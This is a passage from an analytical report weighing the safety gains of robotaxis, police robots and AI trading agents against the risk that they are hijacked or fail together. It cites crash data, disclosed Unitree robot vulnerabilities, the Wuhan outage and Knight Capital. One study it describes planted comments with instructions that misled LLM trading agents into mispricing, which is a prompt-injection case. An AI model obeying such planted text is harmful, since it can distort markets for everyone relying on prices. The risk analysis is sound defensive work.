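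The Argument points out that this counts each death fully against Waymo, though each crash involved several vehicles. By the same measure, human drivers travel only about 56 million miles per fatal crash. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which leaves Waymo with 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Depending on the method, the same two crashes make Waymo look somewhat worse than human drivers, slightly better, or more than three times better. Waymo, Koopman and The Argument all accept that there have been too few fatal crashes to settle the comparison.

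Zipper also argues that cheap robotaxis would lead people to travel more by car. If robotaxis were 20% safer per mile and total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. The arithmetic is correct, but Waymo's measured advantage is far larger than 20%. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates its case, because a fleet with 80% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive five times as far as the cars it replaced to have as many crashes.

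The objection about software updates has the weakest answer. Waymo's record pools many versions of its program, and Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could make the cars far more dangerous by "next Tuesday". In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and the engineer Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be the cause. Waymo did not address that directly, but said that it tests every major update rigorously. Its millions of past miles are decent evidence that this testing works against mistakes, but little evidence that it would work against an update written by an attacker.

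### Why a lower total may not be enough

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that reducing total harm is necessary for safety but not enough. In one thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and annual deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman doubts that people would accept this, and thinks they would be right to reject it.

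He calls such patterns "risk hot spots", meaning harms that share an identifiable feature, such as the same group of victims or the same design fault. A hot spot may also be a danger that a car creates for others by protecting itself, as when it stops in a traffic lane and blocks a fire engine. He proposes that a robotaxi should have to be no worse than human drivers overall, obey traffic laws, meet security standards and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. These would be separate conditions, so a very good result on one could not make up for failing another.

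A country that applied these conditions strictly and refused the cars in Koopman's example would have 30,000 avoidable deaths a year, and the people who died would have as much claim to protection as the children. The conditions make more sense as a list of what a company must fix before it expands, because engineers can often correct a harm that has an identifiable pattern. The conditions also cover harm that crash statistics omit. For example, Waymo's figures include a collision with one of its stopped cars, but not a death in an ambulance that could not get past one.

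### San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a major power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and jammed large intersections. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. With lights out across the city, so many requests arrived together that the replies came late and cars sat waiting.

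Remote assistance is easily overwhelmed. If each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every two hours, nine workers can just about keep up. If a blackout raises that to a minute every ten minutes, the company needs a hundred. The German auditor TÜV SÜD had found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best practice, but a company can follow best practice and still have too few workers when every car needs help at once.

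The Wuhan stoppage had larger consequences. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Smy, in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, puts the fleet at around 1,000. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

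*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service, and after half an hour Lu heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". The trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Another passenger reached an operator through the emergency button in seconds and walked away.

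Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably failed, rather than the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, gives the same explanation and adds that losing the link triggered a safety rule that makes cars stop where they are. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Two days after the stoppage, city officials promised to publish the findings of their investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause.

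If these explanations are right, the cars in San Francisco depended on traffic lights and a limited pool of remote workers, and those in Wuhan depended on a data connection. Problems with these outside systems could have stopped even cars that drove extremely well. Stopping is usually a sensible precaution for a single car that can't determine how to proceed, but a hundred cars stopping together block the roads. In a blackout, this happens just when fire engines and ambulances are likely to need those roads.

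Chinese authorities suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan and stopped issuing new permits nationwide, which also prevented rivals whose cars were running normally from expanding, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. A draft national standard completed that month would require cars to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help on their own. In August, Apollo Go cars reappeared in some of Wuhan's outer districts.

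### From a stoppage to a takeover

No attacker is publicly known to have taken control of a robotaxi fleet. Wuhan's police blamed the stoppage there on a system fault, and nobody has produced evidence of sabotage, though outsiders can't rule it out while the cause remains unpublished. The lack of known takeovers is only mildly reassuring, because large driverless fleets have existed for only a few years and attackers have had little to gain from them until recently.

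A takeover could be much worse than a stoppage, depending on which channel the attacker controls. Someone who cuts a data link can stop cars but not steer them. Someone who gets into the remote assistance system can do whatever the remote workers can do, and accounts differ on what that includes. Zipper writes that these workers occasionally take the controls, while Waymo says they give the car extra information about an unusual scene. The update channel is the most dangerous because whoever controls it can replace the software that drives the cars.

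The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter looked for this kind of access in ordinary buses. In 2025 it tested how an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and another from the Dutch manufacturer VDL communicated, taking both underground to block outside signals. Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over the mobile network, which gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

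Ruter found that Yutong could access its buses remotely, but saw no sign that Yutong had misused that access. Many manufacturers keep similar access for good reason, since it lets them repair a fault in every vehicle without calling any of them in. The risk is greater in a robotaxi because there is no driver to brake or steer, and an update can change how the car does both.

The United States restricts suppliers by nationality. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 bans the sale of passenger vehicles whose software for automated driving or outside communication comes from firms under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule should make it harder for a hostile government to order a supplier to plant a backdoor, but it does not address a criminal who steals an American engineer's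 password or an American employee who takes a bribe.

### What the break-even formula gives

Waymo's figures provide a real routine gain for the break-even formula. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.01, so the cars avoid about 0.2 per million miles. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week and avoiding about one serious crash every eight days, or some 45 a year. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year would avoid about 200.

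Very few taxi drivers crash on purpose, so we can assume no corruption among the drivers the cars replace. If a takeover of the billion-mile fleet caused 2,000 serious crashes, a 10% chance of takeover a year would cancel out the cars' safety gain (200 / 2,000). If it caused 20,000, a 1% chance would be enough. The Dutch criterion gives extra weight to large disasters, which would lower that 1% to 0.1%.

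If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 20,000 cars drive a billion miles in a year. In a fleet that size, the smaller takeover causes a serious crash in one car in ten, and the larger causes one in every car.

| Cars | Serious crashes avoided per year | Loss if one car in ten crashes | Loss if every car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
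| **Break-even probability, any size** | | **10% a year** | **1% a year** |

The gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the fleet, so its size cancels out as before. Even the loss in the last column understates the worst case, because a serious crash counts once however many people it hurts, and an attacker who wanted to kill would steer the cars at crowds.

The dispute over Waymo's crash data matters less than the choice between the two takeovers. If the true reduction in serious crashes is 85%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the 10% threshold falls to about 9%. It falls to about 5% if half of a fleet's miles would not otherwise have been driven. It is also about 5% in Phoenix, where human drivers have only 0.10 serious crashes per million miles. These changes are modest beside the tenfold difference between the two takeovers, and nobody has good evidence about which takeover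 is more realistic.

The Wuhan stoppage offers a little evidence about the harm from an attack that only stops the cars. About 100 cars stopped, and police reported no injuries. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero injuries in 100 stops is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, stopping all 20,000 cars would cause 600 serious crashes, and one such stoppage every three years would cancel out the fleet's safety gain. If delayed ambulances added to the harm, less frequent stoppages would be enough to cancel it out, but the risk of a mass stoppage alone is probably not a good enough reason to keep human drivers.

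The loss should also include the crashes that happen because the fleet is off the road. According to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), Baidu's chief, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers. If that is roughly right and Wuhan's drivers crash about as often as those in Waymo's cities, taking 1,000 cars off the road for four months led to about three serious crashes that the cars would have avoided. The suspension may therefore have done more physical harm than the stoppage. It could still have been the right decision if it led Baidu to fix a fault that would have caused a worse failure later.

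None of this establishes the actual chance of a takeover, which probably rises as fleets grow and become more valuable targets. An attacker may be able to profit without hurting anyone. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% on the day news of the permit freeze came out, and Pony AI and WeRide, two competitors whose cars had kept running, fell by about 2%. Anyone who had bet against those shares and then caused such a stoppage would have made money.

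## Police robots: the promise of consistent force and the flaws found in the machines

A police robot is a machine that does part of a police officer's job by sensing its surroundings and responding to them. Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but police robots have no comparable record of using force well, because with the best-known models a human operator decides whether to use force. Security researchers have repeatedly taken control of the kinds of robot that police forces buy.

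### Why a machine might shoot less

In July 2016 a Minnesota police officer, Jeronimo Yanez, stopped Philando Castile, a school cafeteria worker who was driving with his girlfriend and her four-year-old daughter. Castile told Yanez that he had a gun, which he was licensed to carry. Seconds later Yanez fired seven shots and killed him. Yanez said he thought Castile was reaching for the gun and feared for his own life. A jury acquitted Yanez of manslaughter.

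A robot in Yanez's place would have had no life to lose, so it could have waited to see what Castile took out. If Castile had fired at it, the police would have lost only a machine. Robots do sometimes get shot in place of officers. Fiorillo (2026), testifying to a US House committee on behalf of a robot maker, said that one of the company's robots had been shot while in service.

In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh asks whether a robot that feels no fear or anger should have a narrower right to use force than a human officer. American courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer on the scene might have done. They allow for mistakes because officers decide in seconds and under stress, and in practice they defer heavily to officers who say they feared for their lives. If the law treats a robot as mere property, the robot arguably shouldn't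 defend itself against a person at all.

This seems right about officers who shoot out of fear for themselves, but the law also lets officers use deadly force to protect others, and Castile had two passengers in the car. A robot protecting them would still have had to judge whether he was dangerous, and it could have been wrong. It would also have fired as soon as its settings allowed. If a nervous police department set the threshold for firing too low, every copy of the robot would shoot too early.

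Most of the benefit may come from distance rather than from AI, since an officer who steers a robot from behind a wall has little to fear. But distance can also make killing easier. In 2016 the Dallas police attached a pound of explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill Micah Johnson, who had fatally shot five officers. According to Joh, no American police force had deliberately killed anyone with a robot before.

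### What police forces have deployed

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) sorts these machines by form, capability and autonomy, which is how far a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. Autonomy matters most to the claim that robots would use force consistently, because if an officer controls the robot, its record mainly shows how that officer uses force.

The best-known police robot is Spot, a four-legged machine from the American company Boston Dynamics. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use it. Spot can do some inspections by itself, but in police work an operator guides it with a tablet and makes the decisions. Police in Hyannis, Massachusetts, used a Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. They then arrested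 him with the help of tear gas. The operator said the robot "did its job", which is plausible, though one siege can't show how often officers would have managed as well without it.

Robots that patrol by themselves mostly watch and record. Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. One was in Dublin, Ohio, which planned a two-year trial of a Knightscope patrol robot but withdrew it after less than ten months. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot had identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The robot may have been useless, it may have deterred crime, or there may have been little crime to find. In Salem, Oregon, a police sergeant said that complaints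 about a car park were "drastically down" after a robot trial, but the city had also installed traffic-calming devices.

Neither Kelly nor Proof News compares the robots' use of force with that of officers, and the robots they describe couldn't be used for such a comparison, because operators make Spot's decisions and the patrol robots mainly carry cameras. These deployments therefore don't test the argument that machines would use force more consistently because they feel no fear.

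Singapore plans, more ambitiously, to have AI-driven humanoid robots helping with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

### The flaws in Unitree's robots

Much of the security research concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells very cheap robot dogs. Police in Pullman, Washington; Port St. Lucie, Florida; and Topeka, Kansas, have bought them, according to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*. Topeka paid $5,360 for its first in 2025. Two years earlier, Los Angeles had bought a Boston Dynamics dog for $277,918. A Topeka police spokesman said that other companies made a much better product but the department couldn't afford it.

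In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, came with a remote access service that Unitree had not disclosed to the dogs' owners. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* explains that anyone who found the service could see where the dogs were and watch through their cameras, and could fully control a dog if its owner had kept the factory password. The House China Select Committee's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025) puts the number of connected robots at 1,900. Makris could not say whether Unitree had meant to create a backdoor or had just programmed carelessly. Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected.

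The newer models had a different flaw. In September 2025 the same two researchers showed that someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The US standards agency's record of the flaw, NIST (2025), traces it to firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, which all four models share. Buying a mix of the dogs and humanoids to avoid a common-cause failure would therefore have given no protection against this flaw.

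Makris was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored attempts to warn them. *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial 'revolutionary' robot dog* (Jacques, 2025) describes how their remote-controlled dog has thermal cameras and can map the inside of a building for firearms officers. Even without a weapon, a hijacked dog could endanger officers during a siege by showing a gunman where they were standing. Police in Topeka, Kansas, bought two more Unitree dogs the month after the disclosure, though whether the flaw affected those dogs depends on the model.

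The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. About a year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reported that independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware patch.

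Researchers later found two ways to take control of the G1 humanoid. At the December 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, three researchers described a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published an attack that takes control of a version of the G1 over Bluetooth and could also spread between robots.

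Unitree handled Laflamme's report better. It fixed the cloud part of the problem in July, before he published, but in late August The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed fix for the robot's own software. Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme praised the company's quick response but had not checked the new version himself.

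All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the accounts describes a criminal taking over a police robot. But the demonstrations show that anyone skilled enough to find the flaws could have taken control, so the probability of compromise for a police force with an affected model depended mostly on whether anyone wanted to try.

Robots from non-Chinese companies can have serious security flaws too. Spain's cybersecurity agency recently described three in the Vision 60, a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. An intruder on the robot's own network could steer it or lock out its operator, and the agency knew of no fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new database of publicly disclosed flaws. About half of its 255 robot-specific records include confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

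The US government has nevertheless concentrated on where robots come from. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of unacceptable security risks, partly because someone might "remotely commandeer" them. New foreign models generally can't go on sale without an exemption. Police can keep the robots they have, and manufacturers may supply security updates for them until 2029, according to *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026). Unless the regulator extends that deadline, a police force that keeps an old robot could be unable to fix a newly discovered flaw.

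### One corrupt unit in Baltimore

Human officers can turn against the public too. On 1 March 2017, the authorities arrested seven members of the Gun Trace Task Force, a plainclothes unit of the Baltimore police. The officers had robbed people during traffic stops and house searches, covered up the robberies with false reports, and claimed overtime for hours they hadn't worked. They also planted evidence and resold stolen drugs, according to WMAR's *Massive new report details Baltimore Police Department's role*.

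The corruption predated the unit and extended beyond it. *Anatomy of the Gun Trace Task Force Scandal* (2022), the result of a two-year investigation by the law firm Steptoe, describes a shifting group of officers who discovered each other over their careers and committed crimes alone, then in small groups, then in larger ones. Four of the seven officers joined the unit only in June 2016, but each had been committing crimes for years. Another officer, Victor Rivera, began stealing during searches in the late 1990s because he wanted officers he admired to accept him.

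WMAR reports that the unit ran for three years, but Rivera's thefts began nearly twenty years before the arrests. Most victims did not complain, and the department almost never believed those who did. Eventually a team of FBI agents and trusted Baltimore officers recorded the suspects' phone calls, some during crimes. Four of the seven suspects then pleaded guilty and cooperated, revealing older crimes and naming their former sergeant. Prosecutors had charged 13 officers by the end of 2021.

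### Does corruption spread more slowly than a software flaw?

Corrupt officers need time and trust to recruit a colleague. Steptoe found that those in Baltimore sounded out people they thought would join in and shunned those who might talk. If each corrupt officer recruited one more every year and each hijacked robot infected one more every minute, a single case would grow to more than a thousand in ten years among officers and in ten minutes among robots.

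The ten minutes would require a thousand robots close together. The Bluetooth flaw of September 2025 worked at up to about 30 metres, and Topeka had only three dogs. Laflamme tested the spread of his attack on only two robots in one room. For robots in different cities, the flaw in Unitree's cloud service was the greater danger, because an attacker could reach every connected G1 directly instead of through other robots.

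Software flaws therefore do seem to spread faster among connected robots than corruption does among officers, but the slower spread protected Baltimore less than one might expect, because the department had years to stop the corruption and did not. Honest officers avoided colleagues they suspected but generally didn't report them. In a survey published in 2000, nearly a quarter of the city's police thought that as many as 25% of their colleagues were stealing money or drugs from dealers. These were suspicions rather than confirmed cases, but they hardly suggest a few isolated criminals.

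Kahneman's point that algorithms are easier to correct than people applies to robots only if the manufacturer supplies an update and the robot installs it. Makris warned that an intruder could secretly stop a Unitree robot from installing new firmware. Investigators would also lose sources of evidence if a hijacked robot replaced a human conspirator, since the Baltimore case grew from phone calls and confessions that a robot would not provide.

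### How much depends on the weapons

American police shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year, lawfully or not. There are more than 700,000 officers, so that is a little over one death a year per 1,000 officers. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 robots would prevent one wrongful death a year. If the robots were armed and a takeover led each to kill one person, the break-even probability of a takeover would be 1 / 1,000, or 0.1% a year. If they were unarmed and a takeover led to ten deaths, perhaps because the robots gave away officers' positions, it would be 10%.

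Human corruption raises both thresholds. Suppose 2.5% of officers are corrupt, a tenth of the share that many in Baltimore suspected. If a hijacked robot did no more damage than a corrupt officer, the robots would be worth using at any yearly chance of compromise below 2.5%, even if they never prevented a wrongful shooting. But an armed robot under someone else's control could kill, while Baltimore's corrupt officers mostly stole and lied, so the argument is much stronger for unarmed robots.

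A police robot doesn't have to defend itself, so it needs a gun only to protect other people, and officers nearby can often do that. Joh supports a ban on robots that decide for themselves to use weapons, at least until there are rules on control, security and accountability, but doubts that American police would accept a lasting ban on lethal robots once criminals had armed robots of their own. Limiting robots to stun guns would not remove the danger, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which police used Tasers.

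### Whether police should have discretion

Even a perfectly secure robot might enforce the law too evenly. An officer who finds a teenager drinking in a park can pour the beer away and send the teenager home, while a robot that followed the statute would issue a ticket every time. Joh imagines robots with less discretion than officers patrolling neighbourhoods that software has selected partly on the basis of past arrests. They would act on minor offences there far more often, and their constant presence could feel like an occupation to residents. Officers can also refuse an order to suppress a protest, which a robot might not do.

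But Baltimore's corrupt officers abused their discretion over whom to stop, choosing victims they thought would not complain or would not be believed. Joh accepts that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to know whether an officer's choices have improper motives.

Baltimore had also tried to make its officers stricter by copying New York's "zero-tolerance" policing from 2000. Over the following years it came to judge officers largely by arrests and seizures, and Steptoe found that training, supervision and accountability suffered as a result. This pressure discourages officers from letting the teenager go, but does nothing to stop them from robbing a driver.

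A city could program a police robot to be lenient, for example by giving everyone two warnings before a ticket. Outsiders could check such a rule far more easily than an officer's motives. But the rule would cover only the situations its writers had thought of. Missy Cummings told Proof News that AI decision systems can perform "miserably" in situations unlike those in their training data. The city would also have to admit in writing which laws it doesn't fully enforce.

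Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that police should use robots in "certain situations that have been specified in writing in advance". In a siege or a chemical spill, a robot can keep an officer out of danger, and officers have few minor offences to overlook. On an ordinary street patrol, the officer is usually in less danger, and residents lose more if nobody can let them off with a warning.

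## Finance: steadier trading programs and shared points of failure

A faulty trading program can hurt people who have never dealt with its owner, because it changes prices that other people rely on. Traders also react to one another, so a financial system can fail even if each program in it works well when tested alone.

### Whether software trades without panic

People often buy or sell because others are doing the same. The economist John Maynard Keynes blamed many such decisions on "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act. Software has no such urges, so markets might have fewer bubbles and crashes if programs made more of the decisions.

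In a US Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this on four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They reused an experiment that two economists had run with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. They can also see the price and all earlier trades. Before each turn, every trader says what they would do on white and on blue, so the researchers can identify those who would make the same trade on either signal.

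In one version of the market, the price fully reflects earlier trades and traders do best by following their own signal. In the other, the price moves too slowly, so traders can sometimes profit by following the crowd.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Price reflects earlier trades** | | |
| Followed the signal on both colours | 46% | 61% |
| Made the same trade on either colour | 19% | 9% |
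| **Price moves too slowly** | | |
| Followed the signal on both colours | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade on either colour | 12% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd. When they did ignore their signal, they traded against the majority.

But some of this steadiness was a mistake, because the models mostly overlooked the information in other people's trades. In one session the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales in a row, and a model offered to buy despite bad news, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30. A price of 15.52 already implied a 15.5% chance of 100, and the bad news should have cut that to about 7% (0.3 × 0.155 divided by 0.3 × 0.155 + 0.7 × 0.845), so the model was offering more than twice what the asset was worth.

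A firm trying to make money would probably correct this. When Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the slow market. Their average earnings there rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Competition might therefore push firms towards the version that herds.

Another variation is closer to a common-cause failure. Hansen and Lee swapped the usual meaning of colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. If many firms had relied on the older model, they would all have made the same error at the same time. Today's models are much more capable and probably wouldn't be misled by swapped colours, but they may share errors that nobody has thought to test for.

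Hansen and Lee did not try to model a realistic market. Their traders faced no loan repayments or client withdrawals, which are common reasons for selling in a crash. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress. Stressed markets are the most important case for the claim that software doesn't panic.

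Results from other simulated markets are mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide variety of behaviour in such markets and concluded that it is hard to know whether a bubble will arise. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved unpredictably. So there is decent evidence that AI traders herd less than people, but only weak evidence that they are predictable.

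### When good traders make the same mistake

Even a trader with an excellent record can add to the danger if thousands of others make the same errors. Averaging across traders, however many there are, largely cancels out independent errors but not shared ones, as with the panel of nine AI judges described earlier.

To measure this, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They then removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That is about the same reduction as averaging two independent models, which would halve the variance.

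More capable models were more alike, and it made no clear difference whether two models came from the same company. That is a problem for firms that hope to protect themselves by using several suppliers. However, the evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs came from only seven models.

Agreement helps when the traders are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely.

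The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. In a market with only AI traders, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

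An attacker might therefore misdirect many firms' programs without breaking into any of them, by planting false information where they all look for news. But the test was harsh, because the simulated market had no human investors or conflicting news, and the comments included instructions as well as claims. In a real market, someone who recognised the falsehood could profit by trading against the programs, which would pull the price back. That might take a while, and the trader would need enough money to keep the position open until then.

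### How one weakness reaches many firms

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways a shared model, dataset or supplier could harm many firms at once.

In lending, a shared flaw would start doing harm long before anyone noticed it. Suppose many banks build their credit models with the same free software component, and an undiscovered bias in it makes some borrowers look safer than they are. All these banks charge those borrowers too little interest, and a bank that compares its figures with its rivals' finds nothing odd. When the borrowers default, the banks lose money and cut back lending at the same time, so even sound companies can't borrow. The Bank of England compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble.

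When many investors hold similar positions, borrowing can turn a small fall in prices into a crash. For example, a fund might invest $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money in shares, with lenders limiting its holdings to ten times its own money. If prices fall by 2%, the fund loses $2 million and has $8 million of its own left, so it may hold only $80 million of shares and must sell $18 million worth. One fund can easily find buyers. But if fifty funds have bought the same shares on the advice of the same model, they all have to sell at once, the price falls further, and each has to sell more. The Bank of England notes that AI could also make such crashes rarer by helping firms manage their risks so that fewer have to sell.

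A supplier's breakdown takes effect faster. If many banks run their customer services on one company's model and it goes offline, they may all be unable to make urgent payments. CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 briefly caused this kind of disruption at some banking and payment services. An attacker could also poison the data behind a model that many firms use, or exploit a security flaw they all share. The firms may be slow to work out what has happened, since about half of the firms in a 2024 survey of the British financial sector said they only partly understood the AI they used.

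According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for research, coding help and surveillance rather than for trading, so the danger of AI trading programs herding is mainly a future one. Shared software is already a danger, and AI has increased it by making flaws much easier to find. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about twenty times its normal rate. Each fix makes the software safer but also changes a running system, and the Bank of England expects the faster pace of fixes to cause more errors and outages even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

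The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for firms that adopt AI, including some that concern cyber risk. Such practices help more with weaknesses inside one firm than with herding, because each firm can follow them perfectly and still hold the same shares as everyone else.

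In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was working on simulations of herding by AI agents (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). This work became *Project Logos*, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the British and German central banks. The project uses language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market to study what makes them act alike and how much this amplifies stress. In June, BIS listed the project as ongoing.

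### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

One badly installed software update nearly destroyed Knight Capital, then one of the biggest traders of American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published the details in 2013 when Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders, to prepare for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program. A technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The switch now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

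Power Peg took a customer's large order and sent small orders to the market until they had filled it. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the filled shares, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. After the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders set off millions of unintended ones. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

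Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them because Knight did not treat such messages as alerts. When the trouble started, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The erroneous orders stopped only when Knight shut the system down. A group of investors rescued the company with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a rival the following year.

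Power Peg was not AI, and it was predictably wrong because it did the same thing with every order. Although no attacker was involved, the episode gives a rough idea of what someone who seized a trading system could do. An attacker could also keep much of the firm's loss as profit by buying a rarely traded share beforehand and then making the hijacked program buy it at a much higher price. The main difficulty would be getting away with the money, since the profits would be in a brokerage account that investigators could trace and perhaps freeze.

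### What caps a trading loss

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. The company lost about 7% of the value of the positions it built up. If the limit had been enforced, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000.

This greatly changes the break-even probability. Suppose a trading program earns a firm $5 million a year more than human traders would.

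| What stops the program | Loss from one takeover | When the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, after 45 minutes | $460 million | 1.1% chance a year |
| Staff, after one minute | $10 million | 50% chance a year |
| An enforced $2 million limit | $140,000 | About three takeovers a month |

With an enforced limit, the firm hardly needs to know how likely a takeover is. This is an advantage over robotaxis, where no setting can keep the harm from a deliberate crash small. But the figures hold only if the limit still works after the takeover. If the attacker can change the limit along with the program, the limit offers no protection, so it is better for the exchange, or another firm that handles the trades, to enforce one as well.

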